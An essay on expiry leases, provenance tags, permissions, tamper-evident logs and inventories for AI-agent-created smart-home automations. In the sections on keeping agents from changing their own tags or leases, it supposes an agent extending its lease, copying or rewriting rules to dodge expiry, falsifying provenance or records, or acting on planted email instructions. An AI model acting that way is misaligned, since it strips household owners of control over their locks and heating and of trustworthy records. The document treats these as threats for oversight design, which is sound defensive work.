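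In the empty house in January, the owner is in hospital and the deputy has not answered. If the heating rule only kept the rooms comfortable, it can expire, provided the thermostat falls back to its own frost setting of perhaps 7 °C. If the thermostat has no such setting, the platform should lower the target to 7 °C and maintain that minimum.

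## Should agent-created automations expire by default?

Most home automations run until someone stops them. The argument for reversing this default, so that an agent's rule ends unless someone extends it, has three premises:

1. Many rules that people request serve a temporary need.
2. People seldom remove rules they no longer need.
3. For most devices, an unwanted rule that keeps running costs more than a wanted rule that stops.

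Almost all the evidence comes from thermostats and building controls that people set by hand. Nobody seems to have measured how long home automations last, how many go unused, or whether the rules agents create differ from those people create. Any conclusion about agents is therefore an extrapolation.

### How many rules are temporary?

In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed nine years of data from 1,263 ecobee thermostats in California. The households had invented 514 names for their own schedules. A few names, such as "puppy", "movie time" and "haxhere" (which may refer to a visitor), suggest a temporary need. Many more describe routines, such as bedtimes, mornings and electricity tariffs. The three factory schedules covered 94.3% of the recorded hours, so temporary schedules can't have taken up much of the time.

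Agents may increase the share of temporary rules, because few people would open an automation editor for a six-day visit but many would mention it to an agent. That is a guess, but the argument doesn't need a large share, because whether people remove old rules matters much more than how many were temporary. Suppose that people want each rule for 400 days on average, as in the model for lease terms, and that needs end at random. If a household adds rules steadily for two years and never removes any, it will no longer want 54% of them at the end. If one new rule in five instead serves a need that lasts only a week, the figure is 63%.

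### Do people remove them?

A programmable thermostat usually lets its owner interrupt the schedule with either a temporary override, which lasts until the next scheduled change, or a permanent hold, which lasts until someone cancels it. The guest-room heating rule works much like a permanent hold.

*How People Actually Use Thermostats* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues) reports that the manufacturer Carrier checked 35,471 thermostats over a data connection and found 53% of them on hold. In California the share was 35%. If people used holds only for short exceptions, far fewer thermostats should have been on hold at any one time.

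But people may leave an old hold in place on purpose. Some prefer to set the temperature by hand, and a schedule saves little in a house that is never empty. In an online survey of 192 people, Pritoni, Meier and colleagues (2015, *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats*) found that 57% of the households had someone at home nearly all the time.

Photographs give better evidence of forgetting. Pritoni and colleagues also paid people to send pictures of their thermostats. Ten of the 30 usable pictures showed a hold, and half of those ten owners had said they used the programs. In a survey of 20 low-income families in Wisconsin by Meier and colleagues, 85% said they used the programming features, but photographs showed only 30% of the thermostats running a program and 45% in hold. Both samples are tiny, and some people may have misunderstood the question, but several owners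 apparently believed a schedule was running when a hold had overridden it.

The Californian data show neglect over a longer period. The largest group, 63.4% of the households, used only the factory schedules. Their temperature settings stayed steady from year to year, with no noticeable change even in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. Méndez and colleagues think these households set up the thermostat at installation and never returned to it, though the settings may still have suited them. Households that did customise their thermostats mostly added new schedules to the factory ones instead of replacing them.

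Professional operators forget overrides too. When someone complains about the temperature in an office, staff may override the automatic controls and never release the override. PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists persistent manual overrides among faults that waste energy and often go uncorrected. Building Design+Construction's *Top 5 building HVAC system problems* describes a middle school whose forgotten overrides kept it cooled for full occupancy in midsummer. Often nobody feels responsible for an override. Buildings' *The After-Hours HVAC Blind Spot* notes that the push buttons people use to request after-hours heating or cooling rarely identify who pressed them.

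People might remove agent-created rules even less often, because someone who presses "hold" knows the hold exists, while a user who asked for a warm guest room may not know that the agent stored a rule. But an agent also makes removal easier, because the user can ask it to switch off everything left over from the visit instead of searching through menus. No study shows which effect is larger.

### What an unwanted rule costs

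The only figure for the energy wasted by forgotten overrides alone comes from utiliVisor, a company that sells energy monitoring. Its *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* reports that an outage cleared the overrides at one site, and the site's buildings then used 8 to 25% less energy. This is a single anecdote, and other changes at the time could explain part of the drop.

A larger study, *Prevalence of typical operational problems and energy savings opportunities* (Katipamula, Underhill and colleagues, 2021), examined 151 US commercial buildings and reported median savings of 12% from correcting operational problems. That figure is a rough upper limit on the savings from correcting forgotten overrides in a typical building, since it covers problems of every kind and overrides probably account for only part of it.

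In homes, manual thermostat holds may waste little energy when they end automatically. *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024) cites an analysis of 20,000 ecobee thermostats in which only a small proportion of the data showed overrides raising energy use, by 2 to 4%. The paper also notes that an ecobee hold usually lasts two to four hours. This is weak support for expiry because the analysis did not compare these homes with ones where holds never end.

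Estimates of the harm done by stopping a wanted rule are harder to find in the literature, but the assumptions in the lease model allow a comparison. In that model, an unwanted lamp rule does harm worth 0.1 minutes of a person's time per day, and an unnoticed lapse of a wanted rule wastes 30 minutes. The unwanted lamp rule would have to run for 300 days to do as much harm as one such lapse. An unwanted rule that unlocks a door does harm worth 10 minutes a day, so it would reach the same total in three days.

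So the premise about harm holds for the door almost immediately, but for the lamp only if people leave unwanted rules running for most of a year. It also depends on someone soon noticing when a wanted rule stops. When a heating rule stops, a guest notices the cold room the same evening, and the harm ends when the user restores the rule. But if the rule that closes the water valve during a leak stops, people may not notice until there is a leak, and restoring the rule won't undo the damage.

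"Most devices" is therefore too broad. The premise holds for rules that can do harm unnoticed but whose absence people would quickly notice. These include many heating, cooling and ventilation rules and most unlocking rules.

### Objections to default expiry

Critics of default expiry can fairly object that safety rules must not lapse. Giving those rules a review date instead of a lease meets this objection, and rules for things like guest rooms and porch lights can still expire by default. Deciding which rules count as safety rules is difficult in practice. The platform can partly judge this from the device and the action, since a rule that closes a valve or locks a door is more likely to be protective than one that opens or unlocks it. The platform will sometimes be wrong, so the owner needs a way to correct it.

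Expiry also causes failures. On 6 December 2018 a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile networks. A certificate is a digital credential issued with an end date, after which other software rejects it. Although nothing was wrong with the equipment, O2's customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of the day, and SoftBank's network in Japan also failed.

A household lease can avoid some of this with advance warnings and fallback states, but a badly designed default could reproduce the O2 failure on a small scale. If a family moves house and has an agent write 30 rules in one afternoon, all with the same term, the rules will all expire on the same day, perhaps while the family is on holiday and ignoring notifications. The platform should spread out the end dates of unrelated rules.

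It is harder to explain why agents' rules should expire when people's rules don't. Nearly all the evidence above concerns people, so it supports expiry for hand-made rules at least as well. In building engineering, Fowler (2014) has already proposed something similar for human operators. *Ideas to fuel a sustainable built environment* suggested a button for overrides that would expire after an adjustable period, such as 24 hours. Fowler insisted that operators must remain free to override the system.

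Platforms still have practical reasons to start with agents. An agent can propose an end date from the conversation, so nobody has to fill in another field, and it can write rules faster than a person can keep track of them. Applying leases to existing hand-made rules would also break things that people have relied on for years. A platform could reasonably make leases the default for agent-made rules and optional for new hand-made ones. If people find leases useful, the platform may not need to keep treating the two differently.

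Another objection is that a capable agent could clean up after itself. It might see from the calendar that the mother has gone home, or ask, and then switch off both rules. Software can already do this in a limited way. *Market Barriers and Drivers for the Next Generation Fault Detection* reports that correction software in four buildings fixed several kinds of fault, including overrides that nobody had released.

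But that software stays connected to the building, while an agent may lose access to the home before its rules have finished. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) describes a Home Assistant agent with a temporary access token that the user could also revoke. The agent wrote working automations, but the paper describes no end date for them. Once its token has expired, an agent can't remove the rules it made with it. The same happens if the user cancels a subscription or switches to another company's agent.

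Reliability matters too, though less as models improve. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models on 25 problems, such as failed automations and power cuts. The best average F1 score, which measures how closely a model's commands matched the correct ones, was 48.6%. Most of the models were cheaper or older, and newer ones would probably do better. Agent cleanup is still worthwhile, because a good agent can end a rule on the right day, and the lease is needed only if the agent fails to do so.

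Finally, careful review at creation might make expiry unnecessary, but only when someone already knows the end date. In the guest room case, a reviewer could have asked how long the rules were needed, and the agent could have put Sunday's date in both. A porch light that someone wants "from now on" has no end date yet, so only a later check can catch a change of circumstances. Review at creation can still catch errors such as the wrong bedroom or the wrong phone.

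### Four policies in the guest room

**Expiry for all** is the simplest policy to explain. Every agent-created rule gets a lease, so misclassifying a rule cannot exempt it. The main weakness is that a rule that shuts off the water during a leak would expire on the same terms as one that turns on the porch light. Owners would also get prompts about many harmless rules, and people who get too many prompts stop reading them.

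**Expiry by level of risk** gives short leases to rules that could do harm if forgotten, and longer leases or review dates to others. Google already does something like this with manual holds on its newer Nest thermostats. According to Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat*, most holds can last up to 24 hours, but a hold on the energy-saving Eco setting can continue indefinitely. Dividing holds by energy use is sensible, but a household also has to consider burglary, frost and floods, which are harder to rank.

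**Regular review without expiry** never stops a rule that someone still wants, and it can work well when someone is assigned to do it. Johnson Controls' *Managing a large rural campus efficiently* credits its monitoring service with an 88% reduction in overrides in one month at a university with more than 35 buildings. Like utiliVisor's figure, this one comes from a company that sells the remedy.

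People often learn of a problem and don't fix it. In the study by Katipamula and colleagues, people at only 69 of the 151 buildings acted on any of the opportunities the researchers had identified. *From fault-detection to automated fault correction* (Pritoni, Lin and Chen, 2022) describes similar delay and inaction when software finds a fault but a person has to correct it.

*Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 60,000 pieces of equipment monitored by fault-detection software. On any given day, 40% of the central air-handling units had a reported fault. Many of these faults were mechanical and harder to correct than a forgotten rule, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a homeowner would press "End it now". But a household has no maintenance team, and under this policy an automation stays as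 it is if nobody answers the review.

**Deletion by the agent when the task ends** could match the need most closely, without any prompts if the agent judges correctly. For this to work, the agent must still have access and know that the task is over. If a rule has no natural end, as with the porch light, the agent has no point at which to delete it.

The table shows what each policy would do if the agent omitted "until Sunday", the mother left on 13 December as planned, and the user ignored every prompt. The terms are examples.

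| Policy | Heating rule | Door rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Expiry for all**, after 14 days | Stops on 21 December, after eight unnecessary days | Stops on 21 December, so the phone can open the door for eight extra days |
| **Expiry by risk**, after 14 days for heating and 7 for unlocking | Stops on 21 December | Stops on 14 December, one day after the visit |
| **Review every three months**, no expiry | Runs until someone acts on a review | Still opens the door at Easter |
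| **Deletion by the agent** | Stops on 13 December if the agent learns that the visit is over, otherwise continues | The same |

The order changes if the mother decides to stay until Wednesday 16 December. The seven-day lease could then lock her out on Tuesday if the user missed the prompt, and an agent that relied on the original date could lock her out on Monday. With a 14-day lease or a quarterly review, she would keep her access.

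Nobody has tested these policies against each other in real homes. On the available evidence, the best default is to set expiry by level of risk. The agent would end rules early when it can, and protective rules would get review dates instead of expiry dates. The case for this default is strong for the side door, fairly strong for the heating, and weak for a hall lamp, where a yearly review would work about as well.

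## Keeping agents from changing their own tags or extending their own leases

An expiry date does little good if the agent can change it. An agent with full access to the rule store could extend the door rule's lease from 13 December 2026 to 2036 in the same call that corrects a typo in the rule's name. It could also edit the provenance tag to show the user as the rule's author. To prevent this, an agent must not be able to write the records that limit it. Companies apply the same principle, called separation of duties, when they have one employee approve a payment and another make it. In HearthNet, Zhan and colleagues let only the root agent issue leases, and the librarian agent that keeps the record has no access to devices.

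In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far a record can be trusted when only the software it describes writes it. They studied programming agents, each run by a harness, which is software that calls tools for the model and records what happens. In 28 runs, they made a harness falsify its own record by either leaving out one of the model's replies or adding a sentence the model never wrote. The harness also sealed the record with a hash chain, which exposes later changes. The seal passed its check all 28 times because the record was already false when the harness sealed it.

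Reading the records carefully helped only a little. In another test, the team altered 115 records and asked three AI models to spot the changes. Two models caught 49% of the altered records, and the third caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the genuine ones. Comparing the records with a second record kept outside the harness worked much better. In a later set of runs, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. A home platform can write this second record for automations, since agents have to go through the platform to store a rule there.

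### Self-declared and platform-stamped tags

A self-declared tag is text that an agent types into a rule's name, label or description, such as "Made by HouseHelper for the user, ends 13 December". It may well be true, but anyone who can edit that text could have typed the same words. With a platform-stamped tag, the platform takes the author's name from the account that made the call and writes it in a field that the agent can't edit. The tag is then evidence of which account made the rule, even if the agent was mistaken or hijacked.

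On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, users can edit or remove ordinary tags at any time, and a new value overwrites the old one, according to AWS's *Tag your Amazon EC2 resources*. But users can't edit or delete the "created by" tag, which AWS generates from its own activity logs. On Microsoft's cloud, only the server can fill in who created a resource and when, according to Microsoft's *SystemData interface*. Automatic tagging sometimes fails, for example when AWS's logs grow too large. A home platform should therefore label a rule with no creator recorded "origin unknown" and not assume that a person wrote it.

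The platform can record the account, the time, the tool call and the finished rule itself, but it usually has no access to the conversation. In the door rule's tag, the quoted request, the session number and the model version come from the agent or its maker, and the tag should mark them as claims.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a way to verify the request as well. Each of the user's messages goes through a gateway, a checkpoint on a separate computer, and carries a signature made with the user's secret key. Every tool call must then cite the latest verified message. A home platform that worked like this could attach the user's actual words to the door rule, though it still couldn't check whether the agent had understood them.

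The approver field needs particular care, because an agent could fill it in after a click in its own chat window. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm requires a person's approval before its agent emails a document to an outsider. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed such an email in the chat, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of approving it. The paper concludes that the email broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete.

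*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard with contributors from AWS and OpenAI, also forbids agents to treat a confirmation in their own interface as sufficient authorization. One alternative it describes is a push notification to the user's phone, which the user answers without going through the agent. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a new version.

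### Separate permissions and inherited end dates

If a single "edit automations" permission covers everything, an agent that can fix a rule can also extend it. The platform should separate three permissions:

- **Create:** the agent can store a new rule, with a lease no longer than the platform allows.
- **Edit:** the agent can change a rule's name or description freely, but a change to the trigger, condition or action needs a person's approval.
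- **Renew:** only a person can move the end of a lease to a later date. The agent can ask for a renewal.

The agent should usually be able to end a lease early, but it should need approval to stop a protective rule, such as one that closes the water valve during a leak.

An agent without permission to renew a lease could still copy the door rule on Sunday and get a new lease for the copy. The platform should therefore give the copy the original's end date, and it has to do this itself because a copying tool may be unable to write protected tags. N2WS's *CPM may generate an error in the logs when creating snapshots* reports that the company's backup software could copy a resource but not its AWS-generated tags, because only AWS can write them.

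A replacement that the agent writes from scratch is harder to recognise. Comparing content hashes won't work, because one extra space changes the hash. The platform could look for another rule that unlocks the same door for the same phone, but it would miss a rule that unlocks the door for *any* phone. For locks, the safest test is whether a new agent-made rule unlocks the side door. If it does, it gets the existing rule's end date until a person approves a later one. This will sometimes be a nuisance, since a new rule for the cleaner would also stop on 13 December if the user missed the prompt. The test also has to cover expired and deleted rules, or the agent could wait until Monday and create the replacement then.

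A rule that another rule created should end no later than its parent. *AgentCap* (2026) sets this condition for tokens that agents pass on. The new token can't expire later or permit more calls than the original, and the number of times an agent may pass it on has to fall at each step. Suppose a calendar rule creates door rules for visitors, and its lease ends on 31 March. If it creates a two-week rule for a plumber on 25 March, that rule also ends on 31 March. The platform should compare the end dates when the plumber's rule is created and also check the calendar rule each time the plumber's rule fires, because the user might end the calendar rule early.

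### Tokens that an agent can only restrict

Cryptography can enforce some of these limits even when a rule passes through several agents. With ordinary OAuth, only the server that issues a token can restrict it further, as *AIP* (2026) points out. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues proposed a token whose holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer but can't remove existing ones.

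Suppose the side-door lock accepts commands only from rules with a valid macaroon. The token relies on HMAC, a standard function that combines a key and a text into a short code, from which nobody can work back to the key. It works like this:

1. The platform has a secret key *K*. It chooses an identifier for the token and computes *s₀* = HMAC(*K*, identifier).
2. It adds the restriction "unlock the side door only, when the mother's phone arrives". It uses the previous code as the key: *s₁* = HMAC(*s₀*, first restriction).
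3. It adds "until midnight on 13 December" in the same way: *s₂* = HMAC(*s₁*, second restriction).
4. The agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and *s₂*, and stores them with the rule. It never receives *s₀* or *s₁*.
5. When the rule fires, the platform recomputes the chain from *K*. If it also gets *s₂*, it checks that both restrictions hold before it unlocks the door.

The agent can limit a copy of the rule to daytime by computing *s₃* = HMAC(*s₂*, "between 8 am and 8 pm"). But to remove the end date it would need *s₁*, which it can't work out from *s₂*. Adding "until 20 December" doesn't extend the lease, because every restriction has to hold. *Macaroons* (Madden, 2024) notes that the earliest date always applies. A copy of the rule therefore inherits its end date automatically, as does any rule created with a token derived from the first token.

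A macaroon can also require a fresh proof from a third party. For example, a token for renewing the lease might work only with a proof from an approval app on the user's phone. The agent could hold the token all week but couldn't use it without the proof, which could expire within minutes.

Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it within its restrictions, and only a computer that has *K* can check it. If a vendor's cloud issues the token, the hub in the house needs the same key or a connection to the cloud. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes an alternative called Biscuit, which uses public-key cryptography. Public-key cryptography generally lets a computer check a token without being able to issue one. Madden also warns that macaroons have no formal standard. A home with one hub and one agent probably doesn't need them, because the hub can look up each permission and end date in its own database. They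 become more useful when agents pass work to other agents, and *AIP* reports that Google DeepMind has proposed tokens based on macaroons for this.

### Sunday at the side door

On the morning of Sunday 13 December, the user tells the agent that their mother is now staying until Wednesday and asks it to keep the door rule. The lease ends at midnight. The table shows what happens if the agent tries various calls.

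| The agent tries to… | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the rule, its tag and its lease | Succeeds |
| Move the end of the lease to 16 December | Refused, because only a person can renew |
| Copy the rule | Succeeds, but the copy also ends on 13 December |
| Create a new rule for the same phone, ending on 16 December | Succeeds, but the platform changes the end date to 13 December |
| Name the user as the rule's author in the tag | Refused, because only the platform writes that field |
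| Change the description to "For Mum, until Wednesday" | Succeeds, but does not affect the lease |
| Ask the platform to renew the lease until 16 December | Succeeds, and the platform sends a prompt to the user's phone |
| Disable the rule | Succeeds, because this rule does not protect anything |

A well-designed agent would go straight to the renewal request. When the user approves it with a PIN or fingerprint, the platform changes the end date to 16 December and records the approval. If the user misses the prompt, the rule stops at midnight and the mother could be locked out on Monday, so the agent should tell the user in the chat that the renewal still needs their approval. The platform should display the real end date more prominently than the description, because the description would be misleading until the user approves.

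The extra tap may annoy someone who has just asked for this, but the platform can't determine whether the request came from the user or from text planted in an email. Signed messages would reduce that uncertainty but not remove it because, as Kodathala acknowledges, a planted instruction can still act with the authority of whichever user sent the latest message. The tap is worth the trouble for the lock, but a signed message might be enough for the heating rule, since three more warm days do little harm.

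### A log that shows later changes

The platform should record each of these calls, including the refused ones, in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. It should save the rule and the log entry in a single step, so that neither can exist without the other. Each entry should also include the details of the change. Kasselman and colleagues require a log to include the agent, the user, the action, the decision and the time, but Zhao and colleagues point out that these minimum fields omit the action's details. A log with only these fields could show that someone changed the door rule's lease, but not that the end date moved from the 13th to the 16th.

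A hash chain makes later changes to the log visible. The platform computes a code for each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. The codes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Previous code | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December, 09:42: HouseHelper creates side-door-01, ending 13 December | 0000 | a41c |
| 13 December, 10:02: HouseHelper requests renewal until 16 December | a41c | 5e90 |
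| 13 December, 10:05: user approves renewal until 16 December | 5e90 | c2d7 |

Suppose someone later edits the first entry to make it look as if the rule always had an end date of 31 December. The first entry's code then changes, for example to 08f3, and no longer matches the a41c in the second entry. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the change by recomputing all three codes, but the last code would then no longer be c2d7. If the user's phone has already saved c2d7, the app can detect the mismatch. Kodathala notes that nobody could detect a complete rewrite without a copy outside the platform.

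Crosby and Wallach (2009) stress in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that such logs expose tampering but can't prevent it, and that they work only if someone checks them. Few people will audit their heating rules, so the phone app should compare the codes automatically. Crosby and Wallach also developed a faster structure, based on a tree of hashes. It can prove that a particular event is in a log of 80 million events using 3 KB of data, whereas a simple chain might need 800 MB. A simple chain is enough for a household, which might change a few hundred rules a year.

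An intact chain can still be missing entries. In another part of the example by Zhao and colleagues, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail server delivered four from the agent's account. The home's log can miss actions in the same way if an agent can reach a device without going through the platform.

A permanent log also raises a privacy problem if the quoted request mentions the mother's operation. Kodathala's system encrypts private content and can later erase it without deleting the entry or breaking the chain. The household could remove the words about the operation but keep the record of who made the rule.

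### Honest mistakes

Many provenance tags will probably be lost by accident. Suppose the user asks the agent to tidy up the home's labels. The agent finds a label reading "HouseHelper, ends 13 December" on a single rule, decides it is clutter and removes it. If that label was the rule's only tag, nobody can tell afterwards where the rule came from. A platform-stamped tag would survive because the agent can't edit it.

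Rebuilding a rule can do more damage. If the door rule stops working, the agent may delete it and write a new one because that is easier than finding the fault. On AWS, deleting a resource also deletes its tags. If a home platform did the same, the new rule's tag would contain "Fix the side door" instead of the original request, which mentioned Sunday, and the rule would appear to date from the repair. The platform should offer a "replace" command that keeps the rule's identifier, history and end date. Agents should be able to disable rules but not delete them, as is already the case with Google's Home MCP.

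Restoring a backup can undo a person's decision. Suppose someone steals the mother's phone on Wednesday and the user ends the door rule at once. On Thursday the agent restores Tuesday's backup to fix a problem with the lights, and the door rule comes back with three days left on its lease. The platform should check restored rules against the log, which has to be separate from the backup, and keep the door rule disabled.

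Software can also lose records when no one has asked it to tidy or repair anything. Dai and colleagues found that an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs. For instance, when the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. The saved record did not show that anything was missing.

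### When the agent has an administrator's access

The most serious objection is that many home agents act as administrators. If the user gives the agent a token from their own account, the platform can't tell the two apart. It would tag the agent's rules with the user's name and accept the agent's renewals as the user's. With a separate account, the rules would carry the agent's name, but the agent could still be an administrator. homeassistant-ai's *Home Assistant MCP Server* recommends a separate account as the safer option but still has the user make it an administrator.

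This objection is correct, and no tag or log can fully overcome it. The agent needs its own account without administrator rights, and renewals need a confirmation that the agent's token can't supply, such as a fingerprint on the user's phone. The household must also close other routes to the devices. When Kodathala left two agents' built-in tools switched on beside the gateway, the model used those tools for the sensitive action without ever calling the gateway.

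Until platforms offer such accounts, an outside copy of the log's latest code is useful. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that users of an append-only log must still trust its operator if the operator also runs the system around it. An IETF draft on auditing agents includes independent third-party logging as an option. In a shared home, the other residents' phones could keep the copies. A partner with administrator rights could then add a rule that unlocks the door, but could not secretly rewrite the log to make it look as if the other partner had added it. The copies protect only what the log already contained, so someone who takes over the platform can still add false entries from then on.

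### Maintenance without renewal

Strict separation can also get in the way of useful work. If the family replaces a broken side-door lock, the agent has to change every rule that refers to the old one. Each change alters the rule's content hash, so earlier approvals no longer apply. With 12 such rules, the user would get 12 approval prompts and might stop reading them.

Having the user approve a defined batch of changes avoids most of this. Zhao and colleagues recommend it for agents in general, instead of having the user confirm each action in the chat. The user could approve "replace the old side-door lock with the new one in these 12 rules", and the platform could verify that the agent changed nothing else. This permission might last an hour and would not let the agent move any end dates. Moving rules to a new hub could work the same way, as long as the platform transfers the tags and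 leases itself.

The case is harder when the agent has good reason to think a rule is still needed but can't reach the owner. The platform could allow one automatic 24-hour extension for low-risk rules like the guest-room heating. The platform would set the length and the agent could not repeat the request, so a mistaken agent could add at most one day. A rule that unlocks a door should get no extension, even though the mother might then have to ring the bell.

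## Inventories and the automations they miss

A platform can tag rules and enforce their leases only if it stores them. To track the others too, a household needs an inventory that lists the owner, provenance and lease of every automation in every rule store.

Part of the inventory for the guest-room household might look like this, with three invented rules added:

| Automation | Rule store | Made by | Owner | Ends |
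|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the side door for the mother's phone | Hub | HouseHelper | The user | 13 December 2026 |
| Keep the guest room at 22 °C | Thermostat maker's cloud | HouseHelper | The user | 13 December 2026 |
| "Welcome home": hall lights on, side door unlocked | Voice-assistant account | The user's partner | The partner | 31 December 2026 |
| Unlock the front door at 8 am | Lock maker's cloud | Unknown | The user's late father | No date |
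| Close the water valve when a sensor detects a leak | Hub | The user | The user | Review on 1 March 2027 |

The user should be able to get answers to at least four questions:

- *What did agents make?* The tags identify two rules by HouseHelper. The answer should also include the front-door rule, marked "origin unknown", because an agent may have made it.
- *What can open a door?* Three rules can, including "Welcome home", whose name does not mention a door. The search has to cover every action in a rule and anything else the rule sets off.
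- *What has no living owner?* The front-door rule still belongs to the user's father. Comparing owners with the current members of the household would also catch people who have moved out.
- *What ends this month?* The two guest-room rules and "Welcome home" do.

An inventory's answer should also mention any rule store that did not respond. For example, a home inventory could return "three rules, but the lock maker's cloud has been offline since Tuesday". Devin, a platform for AI programming agents, does something similar when users search their automations by type of agent. According to Devin's *List automations*, the reply includes a total only if the search covered everything.

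### The rule stores in a home and a building

The table gives the usual situation for each kind of rule store, though products differ.

| Rule store | Can another system list its rules? | Do they run if the hub is down? | Do they run without internet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Yes | No | Yes, for local devices |
| Voice-assistant account | Often only the assistant's own app can | Yes, for devices that don't need the hub | Mostly no |
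| Device maker's cloud | Only if the maker offers an interface | Yes | No |
| Lighting bridge | Yes, with a key from the bridge | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat schedule | On some models | Yes | Yes, if the thermostat stores it |
| Script on a device | Partly | Yes | Yes, unless it calls an online service |
| Direct link from switch to lamp | Sometimes, by reading the switch's memory | Yes | Yes |
| Phone shortcut | Usually no | Only if it bypasses the hub | Only if it controls the device locally |
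| Field controller in a building | Usually, with the right tool and password | Yes, if the central server is down | Yes |

A direct link, which the Zigbee and Matter standards call a binding, is an entry in a switch's memory that identifies the lamp the switch controls. The switch signals the lamp directly, so the link can keep working after the owner has forgotten making it.

A thermostat's schedule may be stored in the cloud rather than on the device. Siemens describes a model that gets its schedule online and stays in "Comfort" mode whenever it has no connection or no valid time, so if the internet fails, the heating continues but no longer follows the schedule.

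A rule can also move from the hub to the cloud. SmartThings runs a rule on the hub only if every device and service in it supports local execution, and otherwise runs it in the cloud. Adding one cloud-dependent lamp could therefore make the whole rule depend on the internet.

Field controllers in a commercial building are small computers near the equipment they run, such as a fan or a door. Some controllers on BACnet networks hold their own schedules. Axis' *schedule service* describes a command that lists the schedules on one of the company's door controllers. Its example schedule starts on 12 March 2012 and repeats every weekday with no end date. Tenants may also bring in smart plugs and speakers that the building's operator has never seen.

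### Lists that depend on who asks

Google's Home APIs, which let other companies' apps work with a home, show each app only the automations it created, as GoogleDeveloper explains in *Missing automations in Home APIs*. If a developer changes the app's internal name, the app can no longer list its earlier automations, although they remain in the home. The owner can still find and delete them in the Google Home app, which lists all automations.

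According to a reply in the forum thread *When I create rules through REST API, I can't see this automation*, the SmartThings phone app does not show rules made through the programming interface. But SmartThings' documentation places rules in the app's Routines tab. If the reply is right, a person could check the app and miss the rules that an agent is most likely to have made. The programming interface, in turn, does not list routines made in the app. In *Rules API broken?*, a user got an empty list because the rules in the account were routines from the app. The Advanced Web App, a separate website, shows both kinds.

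A list can also be too detailed. Hue Essentials' *Philips Hue bridge resources* explains that a Hue lighting bridge stores schedules, rules and virtual sensors separately, and that one wall switch may use several of them. An inventory has to group these pieces, or the owner will see several entries for one switch and may delete only some of them.

The best documented gap is in Home Assistant Vibecode Agent, which connects programming agents such as Claude Code to Home Assistant. It had 574 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, according to Vibed Lab's *Coolver/home-assistant-vibecode-agent*. Until late January 2026, it read automations only from Home Assistant's standard file, `automations.yaml`. One user's agent could see only 4 of 159 automations, according to Coolver's *Changelog* (2026). The developer explains that the tool missed automations in additional configuration files and those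 that people had made in Home Assistant's web interface.

If that user had asked whether anything else unlocked the side door, the agent could have answered "no" after checking 2.5% of the rules. The developer fixed this on 27 and 28 January by making the tool request the list from Home Assistant instead of reading files. An inventory should also use the platform's own list where one is available, because the platform has to load every rule it runs.

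### Rules on a Shelly relay

Shelly makes relays, plugs and sensors that can run rules by themselves. Suppose a Shelly relay controls an electric radiator in the guest room, and the agent stores two schedules on the relay, one to turn the radiator on at 6 pm and one to turn it off at 11 pm.

According to Shelly's *Schedule*, a device can hold 20 schedules, and one command lists them all. Each entry has a number, a setting for whether it is enabled, a time pattern and up to five commands. It has no field for a name, a creator or an owner, so the user would see that schedule 3 turns the switch on at 18:00, but not that the schedule was made for the mother's visit.

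Shelly's *Changelog* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Since July, a command to a switch can include a tag that identifies the command's origin. Shelly designed this for individual commands, but a schedule stores whole commands, so the agent could presumably include "HouseHelper" in the stored command and the tag would appear in the list. The agent would still supply the tag itself and could change it.

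Shelly's time patterns are a version of cron with an optional field for the year. The pattern `0 0 18 7-13 12 * 2026` means 6 pm each day from 7 to 13 December 2026. Shelly can also calculate when a pattern will next apply, and gives no date if it never will, so an inventory can find schedules that have ended. A range of days can't cross the end of a month, so a visit from 28 December to 3 January needs two schedules for each command.

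The relay may also hold actions, which run when an event occurs, and scripts, which are small programs. Shelly notes that schedules, actions and scripts on the device work without internet, while scenes and automations in its cloud do not. An inventory therefore has to check four places for a single relay.

Scripts are the hardest to inspect. In tj-smith47's independent tool, *shelly script list* shows each script's name and whether it is enabled and running. But Shelly gives every script a data store that only that script can read. If a script keeps its switching times there, an inventory might list the script but be unable to show when the radiator will come on.

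The inventory must also find the devices. Since 11 November 2026, many Shelly devices have been able to search the local network for others and report their names, models and addresses, according to Shelly's *System*. The searching device leaves itself out of the results and does not save them. A program can also read the schedule of a Shelly radiator valve over Bluetooth, according to Shelly's *Schedules GATT Characteristic*, so searching the Wi-Fi network might not be enough.

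### Reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing the inventory with what the rule stores actually contain. It has five steps:

1. **List.** The platform reads every rule store it can reach, using the account that can see the most, and notes which stores did not respond.
2. **Match.** It compares each rule with the inventory, by identifier and then by content.
3. **Flag.** It marks rules that are missing from the inventory, rules that have disappeared from their store and rules whose text has changed.
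4. **Assign an owner.** It asks the household who wants each unknown rule. Whoever claims a rule becomes its owner and chooses an end date or a review date.
5. **Repeat.** It runs the comparison every night, and again after a new device, a software update or a restored backup.

Until someone claims an unknown rule, the platform should disable it if it unlocks a door, since the family has other ways in, and keep it active if it closes a water valve. A harmless unclaimed rule can have a two-week lease, but a person needs to check a protective one.

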